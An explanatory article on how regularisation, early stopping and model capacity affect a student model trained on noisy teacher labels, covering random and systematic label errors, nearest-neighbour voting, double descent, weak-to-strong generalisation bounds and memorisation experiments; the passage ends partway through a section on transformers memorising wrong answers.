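# Regularisation, early stopping and the fitting of noisy teacher labels

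## What is a noisy teacher label, and what does it mean to fit it exactly?

In supervised learning, a model learns to predict labels from inputs by training on labelled examples, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", or support tickets marked with the department that should handle them. The labels often come from people, and now often from another model. The labelling model is the teacher, and the model that trains on its output is the student. A teacher label is the teacher's prediction for an input, used as the student's training target. Either model may be the more capable one.

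Teachers make mistakes, and a noisy label is one that may be wrong. Training fits the student to all its labels alike, since nothing in the data marks the bad ones. The student has to follow the teacher closely enough to learn from it without also copying its mistakes. Regularisation covers methods that keep a model from fitting its training labels as closely as it could. Two old methods are the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, and early stopping, which ends training before the fit is complete.

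### A teacher that is right on 80% of inputs

Suppose a teacher answers yes or no to whether each of 10,000 emails asks for a refund, and every email has a correct answer. The teacher is right on 80% of them, so 8,000 labels are correct and 2,000 are wrong. The student trains on these labels without seeing the correct answers.

Three different numbers describe how well the student is doing. The training loss is the number that training actually lowers: the average, over the 10,000 examples, of a penalty for the gap between the student's output and the teacher's label. The penalty may be the squared difference, or the cross-entropy, which grows as the student gives less probability to the label. The error against the teacher is the share of new emails on which the student's answer differs from the teacher's. The error against the truth is the share of new emails on which the student's answer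 is wrong. Users care about the last of these, and the training data contain no direct measurement of it. (Where even the best possible predictor makes some errors, the interesting quantity is the excess error, meaning the error beyond that predictor's. In the email case the best predictor makes none.)

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026), a survey of the theory, uses separate terms for the last two: "risk" for error against the truth and "disagreement rate" for error against labels that may be faulty. The two measures can rank predictors in opposite orders. A perfect predictor has zero risk but disagrees with the teacher on the 2,000 of 10,000 labels that are wrong, while an exact copy of the teacher has zero disagreement but is wrong about those 2,000 emails.

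| Student | Disagreements with the teacher, per 10,000 | Wrong answers, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 2,000 | 0 |
| Exact copy of the teacher | 0 | 2,000 |
| Corrects half the teacher's mistakes, adds none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong on 10% of emails, independently of the teacher | 2,600 | 1,000 |

The last two students are equally accurate, yet one scores far worse than the other when judged against the teacher's labels. With two possible answers, student and teacher disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. For the last student, that happens on 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of emails. Student and teacher cannot both be right on more than 80% of emails, so a student that agrees with the teacher on more than 80% must be repeating some of the teacher's mistakes.

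Misfit is the average disagreement between a trained student and its teacher. The training loss is lowest when misfit is zero. In the email case, however, the ideal misfit is 20%, all of it on emails the teacher labelled wrongly.

### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label is a class, such as "yes" or "no". A soft label is a probability, which preserves some of the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose an email asks for a refund, but the teacher puts the probability of that at 0.45. The hard label is "no", which is wrong and doesn't show that the case was close, whereas the soft label of 0.45 shows that the teacher was only just on the wrong side of 0.5.

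Teacher labels can also be softened on purpose. A network computes a score for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number above 1, called the temperature, before this step brings the probabilities closer together. If there are two classes and their scores differ by 4, the higher-scoring class gets a probability of about 0.98 at temperature 1 and about 0.73 at temperature 4.

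A student fits a soft label exactly when it outputs the same probability as the teacher, such as 0.45. Cross-entropy is then at its minimum, which is above zero whenever the teacher is uncertain. Soft labels carry more information than hard ones, but a soft label from a confidently wrong teacher is hardly better than a hard one.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The 2,000 mistakes could have arisen in two different ways, and how much regularisation can help the student depends largely on which it was.

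Suppose first that a flawless teacher labelled the emails and a clerk then flipped each label with probability 0.2, without reading the email. These are random label errors: nothing in an email predicts whether its label is wrong. Angluin and Laird proposed this model of noise in 1988, and Diochnos gives the short argument for why it is benign. A student can disagree with a flipped-or-not label by being wrong where the label is right, or by being right where the label is wrong. Writing η for the flip rate, the two cases add up to

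disagreement rate = (1 − η) × risk + η × (1 − risk) = η + (1 − 2η) × risk.

At η = 0.2, expected disagreement is 0.2 + 0.6 × risk. Each extra percentage point of true error adds 0.6 points of expected disagreement, so the two measures rank students in the same order. The formula applies to fresh labels. On the 10,000 training labels, a flexible student can get its disagreement below 20% by fitting individual flipped labels, which is how exact fitting does harm.

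Now suppose that the teacher reads every email and labels it a refund request whenever the word "refund" occurs. It therefore mislabels every email that thanks the company for a refund. This is a systematic teacher error, meaning that the wrong labels follow a pattern in the inputs, which a student can learn and apply to new emails. The formula above no longer holds. If the teacher's risk is 20%, the formula predicts that an exact copy of the teacher would disagree with it on 32% of emails, but the true figure is zero. More labels from this teacher do not help, because they follow the same rule.

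*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of label noise. In symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of flipping to any other class. In class-conditional noise, the chances depend on the true class, and in instance-dependent noise they also depend on the input. A model's mistakes are instance-dependent almost by definition, because a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so the input determines the label. Theory and methods have mostly dealt with the easier kinds. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, observed that most existing algorithms assumed noise independent of the input, because input-dependent noise is hard to model.

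Some teachers do make random errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists random variation from sampling, the usual way of drawing text from a language model, as a source of random error alongside systematic error. A mistake can also be a function of the input that a given student cannot learn. If the teacher's errors depend on quirks of its weights that leave no simple trace in the emails, they may be as unpredictable to the student as the clerk's flips. Whether an error counts as systematic therefore depends on both the teacher and the student. Fitting a wrong label that no general pattern in the student's data predicts is usually called memorisation, whereas a student that picks up the refund rule has generalised, even though the rule is wrong.

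Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a mid-sized text classifier on 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled, then deliberately made some of the labels wrong. With the original labels, the classifier reached 86.9% accuracy. Replacing 20% of the labels with a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while replacing 20% with the wrong option that earlier models most often confused with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points. This is one run per condition on synthetic data, and Khan and Misri chose the confusable options by looking at test items, which may exaggerate the gap. The examples given wrong labels were still chosen at random, so even the confusable errors were only partly systematic. A teacher whose errors follow a consistent rule could well do more damage at the same error rate.

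### Where teacher labels come from

Knowledge distillation trains a small student to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher, or of an ensemble, so that the student can be used in its place. In Hinton and colleagues' 2015 version, the student minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one against the true labels and one against the teacher's softened probabilities. The weight on the true labels can be zero, and must be when there are no true labels. *SLaM* (2023), a method for distillation on unlabelled examples, observes that the teacher's errors on these examples depend on the input. It uses the teacher's confidence to judge which labels to doubt, and also uses the fact that the right answer is often among the teacher's top few guesses.

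People use self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture, to get a better model, yet a perfect copy of the teacher would be no more accurate than the teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) studied how closely students match their teachers. They first trained a small network on only 200 images of handwritten digits, which gave a teacher with 84% to 86% accuracy, close to that of the teacher in the email case. With enough teacher-labelled images, a student with the same architecture agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images, but it copied the teacher's mistakes too and was no more accurate.

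The results were different for a larger network on a harder task, classifying photographs into 100 classes. With a small set of teacher-labelled images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As Stanton and colleagues added more images, the student agreed with the teacher more and became less accurate. When they used an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, agreement and accuracy rose together, though accuracy rose only slightly. So matching the teacher closely helps when the teacher has learned much that the student would not learn by itself, but can otherwise reduce the student's accuracy. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between students' agreement with the teacher and their performance.

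Pseudo-labelling starts from a small set of examples with true labels and a large set without. A teacher model trains on the first set and labels the second, then a student (often the same model again) trains on both. The teacher has seen little data, and its errors can cluster. Diochnos points out that such a model may be wrong more than half the time in some regions of the input space. Most labels in such a region are wrong, so a student that averages over neighbouring examples to protect against random errors will settle on the wrong answer.

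In weak-to-strong training, the teacher is less capable than the student, the reverse of the usual arrangement, and the student already has abilities that the teacher lacks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced this set-up in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a stand-in for a future in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They train a small model on true labels, use it to label new examples, and train a large model on those labels. They also train the same large model on true labels to see how accurate it could have been. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its teacher. This happened in most of their experiments, but the size of the improvement varied widely.

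Their measure of the degree is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same student trained on true labels. Say the email teacher scores 80%, the student trained on its labels 86%, and the same student trained on true labels 95%. The student has made up 6 of the 15 missing points, a PGR of 40%. An exact copy of the teacher has a PGR of zero, and a student that ends up worse than its teacher has a negative one.

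Because PGR is a ratio, it can mislead when students have different ceilings. In an image experiment, Burns and colleagues used a teacher with 56.6% accuracy. One student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of about 58%. A stronger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of about 42%. The stronger student was more accurate but had a lower PGR because it fell further below its own ceiling.

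### Fitting every label, and stopping short of it

Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the 2,000 wrong ones, so that the training error is zero. A student with only a handful of adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) cannot fit all 10,000 labels exactly. A student with more parameters than training examples is overparameterised, and it usually has enough freedom to fit any labels, even random ones. Interpolation determines what the student does only on the 10,000 training emails, so two students that both fit every label may differ a great deal on new emails.

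Students normally learn by gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly makes the small change that would lower the training loss fastest, often for many thousands of steps. Early stopping ends this process before the training loss reaches its minimum. Usually, one sets aside some labelled examples, checks the loss on them periodically, and stops training when that loss begins to rise. If the teacher also labelled those examples, the check measures error against the teacher, which is the wrong quantity whenever the teacher's errors are systematic.

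The ridge penalty changes the target instead of the stopping point. With squared loss, the student minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where n is the number of examples, f(xᵢ) the student's output for input xᵢ, yᵢ the teacher's label written as 0 or 1, and ‖w‖² the sum of the squared weights. The strength λ sets the price of large weights. At λ = 0 only the fit counts. As λ grows the weights shrink towards zero and the student stops responding to its input.

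Suppose the student could answer every email correctly with weights whose squares sum to 50. Its squared loss against the teacher's labels would be 0.2, because it is off by 1 on a fifth of them. Suppose also that fitting all 10,000 labels exactly takes weights whose squares sum to 400. With λ = 0.001, the loss plus penalty is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 for the correct student and 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 for the interpolating student, so the correct student has the lower total. With λ = 0.0001, the totals are 0.205 and 0.04, so the interpolating student has the lower total.

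These numbers are based on the assumption that a student needs larger weights to fit the teacher's mistakes. That is plausible for the clerk's random flips, since each one needs its own exception. But a student might reproduce the refund rule with smaller weights than the correct answer would take, and then the penalty would not favour the correct answer at any value of λ.

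## Why can fitting imperfect labels exactly make predictions worse?

The simplest student that fits every label stores all 10,000 labelled emails and gives a new email the label of the most similar stored one. It has no weights to penalise. Cover and Hart (1967) analysed this nearest-neighbour rule in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. The rule's training error is zero because each stored email is its own nearest neighbour.

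### One neighbour or fifteen

Suppose the clerk flips each correct label with probability 0.2, and similar emails have the same correct answer. The nearest neighbour of a new email then has a flipped label 20% of the time, so the student, which copies that label, is wrong on 20% of new emails. When it is scored against fresh labels from the same clerk, its error rate appears to be 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 32%, by the formula for random errors, even though it matched every training label.

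Now let the student take a majority vote among the 15 nearest emails. It goes wrong only if at least 8 of the 15 labels are flipped, which has probability

Σⱼ₌₈¹⁵ C(15, j) × 0.2ʲ × 0.8¹⁵⁻ʲ ≈ 0.0042,

or about 0.4%. Smaller votes help less: the error is 10.4% with 3 neighbours, 5.8% with 5 and 3.3% with 7. On the training emails, the vote of 15 overrules nearly every flipped label and hardly any correct one, so it contradicts about 2,000 of the 10,000 labels. That is the ideal misfit of 20%, and the student reaches it without knowing which labels are wrong.

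*On the Resistance of Nearest Neighbor to Random Noisy Labels* (Gao, Yang and Zhou, 2016) proves general versions of both results. If the flip rate is τ for both classes and the input determines the correct answer, the error of the nearest-neighbour rule tends to τ as the data grow, so adding more labels never removes it. The error of a vote tends to the lowest possible if the number of voters grows without limit while their share of the data shrinks to zero. The second condition keeps the voters close to the new input. With a fixed amount of data, adding voters averages out more flips but includes emails further away, whose correct answer may be different.

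The vote is less reliable when the two classes have different flip rates. Suppose the clerk turns 40% of the "no" labels into "yes" and never does the reverse. If 30% of a certain kind of ambiguous email really ask for a refund, "no" is the better answer for that kind. But the share labelled "yes" is 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 58%, so a large vote gives "yes". Gao and colleagues call such inputs "totally misled". *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* (2019) gives a family of examples in which the ordinary vote never reaches the best possible error, however much data it has.

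### The same number of errors in one place

Averaging works because the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones around almost every email. Throughout the table, 20% of the labels are wrong, and only the location of the wrong labels changes. The table leaves out emails near the edge of a region, which have neighbours on both sides of the edge.

| Where the wrong labels are | Error of nearest neighbour | Error of a vote of 15 |
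|---|---|---|
| Everywhere, with probability 0.2 | 20% | 0.4% |
| In a third of the inputs, where 60% of labels are wrong | 20% | 26% |
| In a fifth of the inputs, where every label is wrong | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, all 15 voters agree on the wrong answer, so the vote reproduces the teacher's mistake. The training data contains no sign of this, because the vote contradicts almost none of the labels. In the middle row, voting does harm, because 60% of the labels are wrong but the vote is wrong on 79% of the region's emails.

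Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, make this dependence on position precise. They allow any pattern of wrong labels and measure their spread by the smallest distance between two mislabelled points. They prove that, with enough data, a vote among neighbours can tell almost all good labels from bad ones, but the number of neighbours it may use shrinks as that distance shrinks. In a two-dimensional simulation, they placed 100 mislabelled points on a square grid, added 100 correctly labelled points, and let 10 neighbours vote. As they tightened the grid, accuracy fell and the vote needed more correctly labelled points to make up for it.

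The same team used votes to find and delete suspicious labels before training image classifiers. This matched or beat rival methods when wrong labels were spread evenly over the classes, but did worse than them when the mislabelled images in each class all had the same wrong label, as happens when a labeller confuses two similar categories.

### What noise costs in least squares

For a linear student, the error added by fitting label noise has an exact formula. Suppose each input x is a list of d independent standard normal numbers (an isotropic Gaussian input), the truth is a weighted sum x·β, and each of n labels equals the truth plus a random error of variance σ². Least squares then sets the student's weights to minimise the squared training loss.

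When d is larger than n, many weight vectors fit every label exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm fit, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. Gradient descent converges to this fit when it starts from zero weights, as Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) recall in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*. This happens because every step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, and the minimum-norm fit is the only exact fit that is such a combination.

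The part of the excess error that comes from noise is, on average,

- σ² d / (n − d − 1) when d ≤ n − 2,
- σ² n / (d − n − 1) when d ≥ n + 2,

and infinite for the three values in between. Breiman and Freedman derived the first expression in 1983, and Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, added the second. Above n there is also a bias term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/d), which would be there even with perfect labels. The n training inputs span only n of the d dimensions, and the minimum-norm fit leaves the weights at zero in all the others, so on average it misses a share 1 − n/d of the signal.

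For n = 100 labels, the terms are as follows. The last column takes σ² = 1 and ‖β‖² = 5.

| d | Noise term, in units of σ² | Bias term, in units of ‖β‖² | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 99 to 101 | infinite | about 0 | infinite |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100.1 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 0.09 | 11.6 |
| 150 | 2.04 | 0.33 | 3.71 |
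| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 3.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 4.61 |

Each row is a separate problem with the same total signal. A student that always predicted zero would have an excess error of 5, and least squares has twice that at d = 90. The training loss doesn't show this problem, because its average, σ²(1 − d/n), falls as d grows, to a tenth of σ² at d = 90 and zero at d = 100.

### Why the error peaks near d = n

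Suppose d ≥ n and one training label has an error of size ε. To fit that error without changing its fit to the other n − 1 examples, the student must change its weights along the part of this example's input that the other inputs do not span. This part lies in a space of d − n + 1 dimensions. If its squared length is r², the weight change has squared size ε²/r², which is also the expected squared change in the prediction on a new isotropic input.

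The squared length r² follows a chi-squared distribution with d − n + 1 degrees of freedom, and the average of 1/r² is 1/(d − n − 1). Summing over the n independent label errors gives σ² n/(d − n − 1). At d = n only one dimension is left over, so r² is often close to zero, and fitting a small label error then requires very large weights. At d = 1,000 there are 901 leftover dimensions, so the student can fit each wrong label with a small adjustment that barely affects other inputs. When d is below n, the student cannot fit every label, but as d approaches n the data barely constrain some directions, and noise again produces large weights.

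In double descent, a model's error falls as the model grows, rises to a peak where the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Belkin and others named the pattern, but the peak was already known. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces it to theoretical work by Opper and colleagues and to curves that Duin plotted from real data.

Belkin and colleagues studied how error changes as a model grows by giving a student 40 labels and p of 100 relevant features, chosen at random. With ‖β‖² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, their formula gives an excess error of 1.00 with no features, infinity around p = 40, and 0.63 with all 100. The largest student does best, but this depends on choosing the features at random. If the features are added in order of importance, with squared weights falling as 1/j², a student with about 14 features has an excess error of 0.08, while students with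 more than 40 features get no lower than about 0.40.

In this model, the squared weights of the features the student lacks add to σ², so a teacher's mistake that depends on those features acts as random error for this student.

The formulas describe the special case of independent Gaussian features. *Shaping double descent in quantum extreme learning through model design* (2026) uses these features for teaching and notes that they are often of little practical use. The peak also occurs without Gaussian inputs. Belkin and colleagues found it in a model built from Fourier waves, and *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) revisits that model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading double descent as a rule that larger models always generalise better.

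Exact fitting is not necessarily the best choice even in the second descent. Hastie and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs, a well-chosen ridge penalty predicts better than the minimum-norm fit at every ratio of d to n. But when the true signal lies mainly along the directions in which the inputs vary most, the best penalty can be zero, in which case exact fitting does no harm.

### With enough data, the student becomes its teacher

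Given enough labels, random errors in them add almost nothing to the prediction error. When d = 10, the noise term falls from 0.11σ² at 100 labels to 0.01σ² at 1,000 and 0.001σ² at 10,000.

Suppose instead that the labels contain no noise but the teacher has the wrong weights, β + δ, with ‖δ‖² = 0.2. Least squares needs only ten examples to recover β + δ exactly. The student's excess error is then 0.2, and more examples do not reduce it. The fit is stable and the weights are moderate, and the excess error comes entirely from learning the teacher's rule correctly.

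The argument also applies to nonlinear models. If t(x) is the teacher's label and f(x) is the student's output, the squared training loss approaches the average of (f(x) − t(x))² over all inputs as the number of examples grows. This average reaches its minimum of zero only when f equals t on almost all inputs. So if the student can represent t and training finds the minimum, the student becomes a copy of the teacher. The same holds for cross-entropy with soft labels.

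With the clerk's random flips, by contrast, the best fit at each input is the average label, which is 0.8 when the correct answer is yes and 0.2 when it is no. Rounding this average gives the correct answer every time. With unlimited data, the student therefore learns to avoid random errors but reproduces systematic ones more closely. Stanton and colleagues saw a partial version of this effect in their photograph experiment. Experiments are needed to determine how closely large language models copy a weak teacher.

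### How much a student gains by failing to fit

A student that cannot represent its teacher has to leave some disagreement, and under certain conditions all of it is improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved this for squared error in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Let g be the truth, t the teacher, and s the student's best fit to the teacher over all inputs. Write ‖a − b‖² for the average squared difference between two predictors. Suppose that g is one of the functions the student can represent, and that those functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. Then

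‖s − g‖² ≤ ‖t − g‖² − ‖s − t‖².

The student's squared error is at most the teacher's squared error minus the misfit. For example, if the teacher's squared error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's squared error is at most 0.06.

The proof takes a few lines. Move from s a small fraction a of the way towards g. By convexity the student can represent the new function, and since s was the best fit, the new function is no closer to the teacher:

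‖s + a(g − s) − t‖² ≥ ‖s − t‖².

Expanding the left side, cancelling ‖s − t‖² and dividing by a leaves

2⟨g − s, s − t⟩ + a‖g − s‖² ≥ 0,

where ⟨u, v⟩ is the average of the product u(x)v(x). Letting a shrink to zero shows that ⟨g − s, s − t⟩ ≥ 0. Finally,

‖g − t‖² = ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − t‖² + 2⟨g − s, s − t⟩ ≥ ‖g − s‖² + ‖s − t‖²,

which is the result.

When the student trains only a final linear layer on fixed features, it can also move in the opposite direction, so the inner product is exactly zero and the bound becomes an equality. Of the teacher's error of 0.10, the student then reproduces the 0.06 that it can express and drops the 0.04 that it cannot. In simulations with linear final layers, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain almost exactly equalled the misfit.

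If the student can represent everything the teacher does, then s = t at the optimum and the misfit is zero. The bound then guarantees only that the student is no worse than the teacher, whose error is 0.10, and the student does not improve on the teacher, whatever its other abilities.

Regularisation can exclude the teacher from the set of functions available to the student by making that set smaller. If the student is linear, limiting the sum of its squared weights, as a ridge penalty does in effect, keeps the set convex, so the bound still applies when the truth is within the limit and the teacher is outside it. With isotropic inputs, true weights of (1, 0), teacher weights of (1, 0.5) and a limit of 1, the best permitted fit to the teacher is about (0.89, 0.45), which cuts the squared error relative to the truth from 0.25 to 0.21. Most of the teacher's error remains because shrinking the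 weights reduces the correct part along with the wrong part. If the teacher's weights had a smaller sum of squares than the true weights, any limit that allowed the true weights would also allow the teacher's.

### When the assumptions fail

If the true function is outside the student's set of functions, the student may be failing to learn things the teacher has right. With a perfect teacher and a misfit of 0.04, the student's error is 0.04, but the bound would give −0.04. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that an eight-layer network taught a two-layer one, the misfit almost exactly matched the student's loss in accuracy. The same thing happened with the two-layer network as teacher when both networks had little data for learning their features. The teacher then had better features than its eight-layer student, so a larger model is not automatically the stronger one in the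 sense the theorem needs.

A second theorem in the same work covers the case where the student's best possible error is ε > 0 and the number of labels n is finite. It adds terms of order √ε and n^(−1/4) to the bound, and these can dominate it. Ignoring unknown constants, ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000 each add about 0.1, which is as large as the teacher's error in the example above.

On a real task, predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the team trained the same large pretrained model separately on labels from each of eight small teachers. In all eight cases, the student's error was higher than the teacher's error minus the misfit. With the best teacher, the student's error was 1.07 and the difference was 0.90. The difference was still useful for choosing among the students, since the student with the smallest difference also had the smallest true error. However, calculating it requires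 the teacher's true error, and therefore some true labels.

Convexity fails for most neural networks in which all the weights are trained, because the average of two networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network of the same size. The bound can then fail too. For example, if the truth is 0 everywhere, the teacher always answers 0.6, and the student can only output the constant 0 or the constant 1, the student fits the teacher best by outputting 1. The teacher's squared error is 0.36 and the misfit is 0.16, so the bound would limit the student's error to 0.20, but the student's actual error is 1.

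### Other losses

Squared error suits numerical predictions better than classes. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the bound to Bregman divergences, a family of measures of difference for which a similar projection argument works. The family includes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two sets of probabilities, which underlies cross-entropy. For a convex set containing the truth, the student's cross-entropy against the truth is at most the teacher's minus the KL divergence between student and teacher.

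The order of the teacher's and student's probabilities matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. This result requires the student's probabilities first, but people normally train with cross-entropy, which puts the teacher's first. The result also concerns cross-entropy, so it does not guarantee that the student gets more answers right.

Even a single layer of weights that outputs probabilities violates the convexity assumption. Mulgund and Pabbaraju avoid this problem by using a weighted average of k such layers as the student, which adds an error of order √(c/k) for c classes. With k = 100, the added error is about 0.14 for two classes and 3.2 for a thousand, again leaving out the constant. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) derives a related bound without assuming convexity.

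In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's tests on four text datasets, the smallest GPT-2 model taught three larger versions. Each student had a lower test loss than the teacher, and larger students had both lower loss and more misfit, meaning disagreement with the teacher. But the misfit was consistently bigger than the gain, meaning the student's improvement over the teacher. The students could not fit the task perfectly even with true labels, so part of their disagreement with the teacher was their own error. When Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead measured both models against the best student trained on true labels, which the student could represent by construction, the gain followed the misfit much more closely.

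## Do large networks memorise wrong labels, and when in training?

Large networks can fit their training labels perfectly, even when the labels are pure noise. Whether this harms the student depends partly on when it happens, because if the student learns the general pattern first, training could be stopped before it memorises the wrong labels.

### Random labels: the experiments of 2016 and 2017

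Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random class, and trained standard image networks on the result without changing any other setting. A network with 1.65 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.8% on test images, no better than guessing. The four other networks they tried each fitted at least 99.3% of the random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels.

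On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of random labels. Adding weight decay (a ridge penalty) and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, reduced this only to 91.2%. Weight decay stopped one of the CIFAR-10 networks from fitting random labels, but not the others.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced only a share of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks fitted the training set perfectly whatever the share, and test error rose steadily towards 90% as it grew. So the networks learned from the remaining correct labels and memorised the wrong ones.

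*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle. If these networks generalised well because they could express only simple functions, they should have had a high training error on random labels. But memorising labels takes relatively few weights. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For 50,000 images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of what their 1.65-million-parameter network had.

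These results show that networks can memorise, but not that they do so when there is a pattern to learn. To find out, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a two-layer network 100 times, each time from a new random start and for a single pass over the data. They recorded how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real images and labels, it classified many examples correctly in nearly every run and others incorrectly in nearly every run. When random noise replaced the images, the error rates of individual examples differed no more than chance would produce. The easy examples presumably fit patterns that many others share, which the network learns in the first pass.

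According to the survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), Arpit and colleagues found that networks reached high accuracy on held-out examples early in training, even when some of the training examples were noisy. They also found that well-tuned dropout made noise harder to fit and did not reduce accuracy on real data.

### Why the shared pattern usually comes first

Suppose a student is trained on the 10,000 emails with 2,000 randomly flipped labels. It scores each email by multiplying a shared weight by a feature that points to the correct answer, then adding a private weight that affects only that email. It then turns the score into a probability. All weights start at zero.

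At the first step, 8,000 labels push the shared weight towards the correct answer and 2,000 push it the other way. The net push is 6,000 times as strong as the push on any private weight. The shared weight therefore settles almost at once, at the value that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 on every email. The student is then right about all 10,000 emails, and its answers differ from the teacher's only on the 2,000 with flipped labels. Only the private weights can lower the loss much further, and they slowly grow until they outweigh the shared weight on those 2,000 emails.

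In this toy student the memorisation is harmless, because a new email has a private weight of zero. In a real network, the adjustments that fit one email also affect predictions for similar ones. But according to the survey, Maennel and colleagues give much the same explanation for real networks: early in training, the gradients from mislabelled examples largely cancel, while those from examples of the same class add up.

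The errors cancel only if they are random. Under the refund rule, all 2,000 wrong labels push the weight on the word "refund" in the same direction as the genuine requests do. The student then learns the mistake in the same early phase as everything else, so stopping early doesn't remove it.

### Two methods built on the order

The small-loss rule treats examples with a low loss early in training as correctly labelled. Once the toy student's shared weight has settled, its cross-entropy is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 on each correct label and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 on each flipped one. Dropping the 2,000 examples with the highest loss would remove exactly those with flipped labels.

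In practice, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled examples overlap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *ChronoSelect* that the small-loss rule needs a threshold or a known noise rate, and that it has trouble with correctly labelled examples near the boundary between two classes. Their method keeps four running averages of the predictions for each image, weighted from older to more recent epochs (passes over the data). It counts a label as clean only if the loss against that label falls from each average to the next and the predictions for two altered versions of the image agree. A systematic error would probably pass both this test and the small-loss rule, because the student learns it early and its loss falls like that of a correct label.

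Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, instead try to hold the student at the early stage while training continues. For each example i they keep a target tᵢ, which is a running average of the student's own predictions pᵢ, and they minimise

cross-entropy + (λ/n) Σᵢ ln(1 − ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩),

where ⟨pᵢ, tᵢ⟩ is the sum over classes of the product of the two probabilities. The second term gets lower as the prediction and the target agree more.

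Suppose an email's label has been flipped, and the prediction and the target both give the correct answer a probability of 0.8. If the student switches to giving the flipped label 0.8, its cross-entropy falls by 1.39, but the penalty rises by 0.75λ. At λ = 2, the switch therefore raises the total loss. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) describes the aim as keeping the gradients from correct labels large and preventing those from wrong labels from dominating late in training.

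The results depend on the form of the penalty. When Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues kept the averaged targets but trained with ordinary cross-entropy, the targets eventually fitted the noise and accuracy fell. They also tried a penalty based on KL divergence on CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, and accuracy fell as they strengthened it. Any version of the method also preserves the student's early predictions, including systematic errors it had already learned.

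### How a language model stores a wrong answer

The work so far used image networks. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from scratch on two text tasks with a few wrong answers in the training data.

The first task was adding two four-digit numbers. Of 40,000 training sums, 5% had a wrong answer in which every digit differed from the correct one, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. Du and colleagues scored the first digit of the answer. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had trained only on the wrong one. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers. By the end of training at step 12,000, it reproduced nearly all of them and still got nearly all new sums right.

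The second task used two-hop questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The training text contains the facts that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer an unseen question, the model has to use Drew, the bridge person, as an intermediate step. It could give a memorised wrong answer by linking the question directly to the wrong name.

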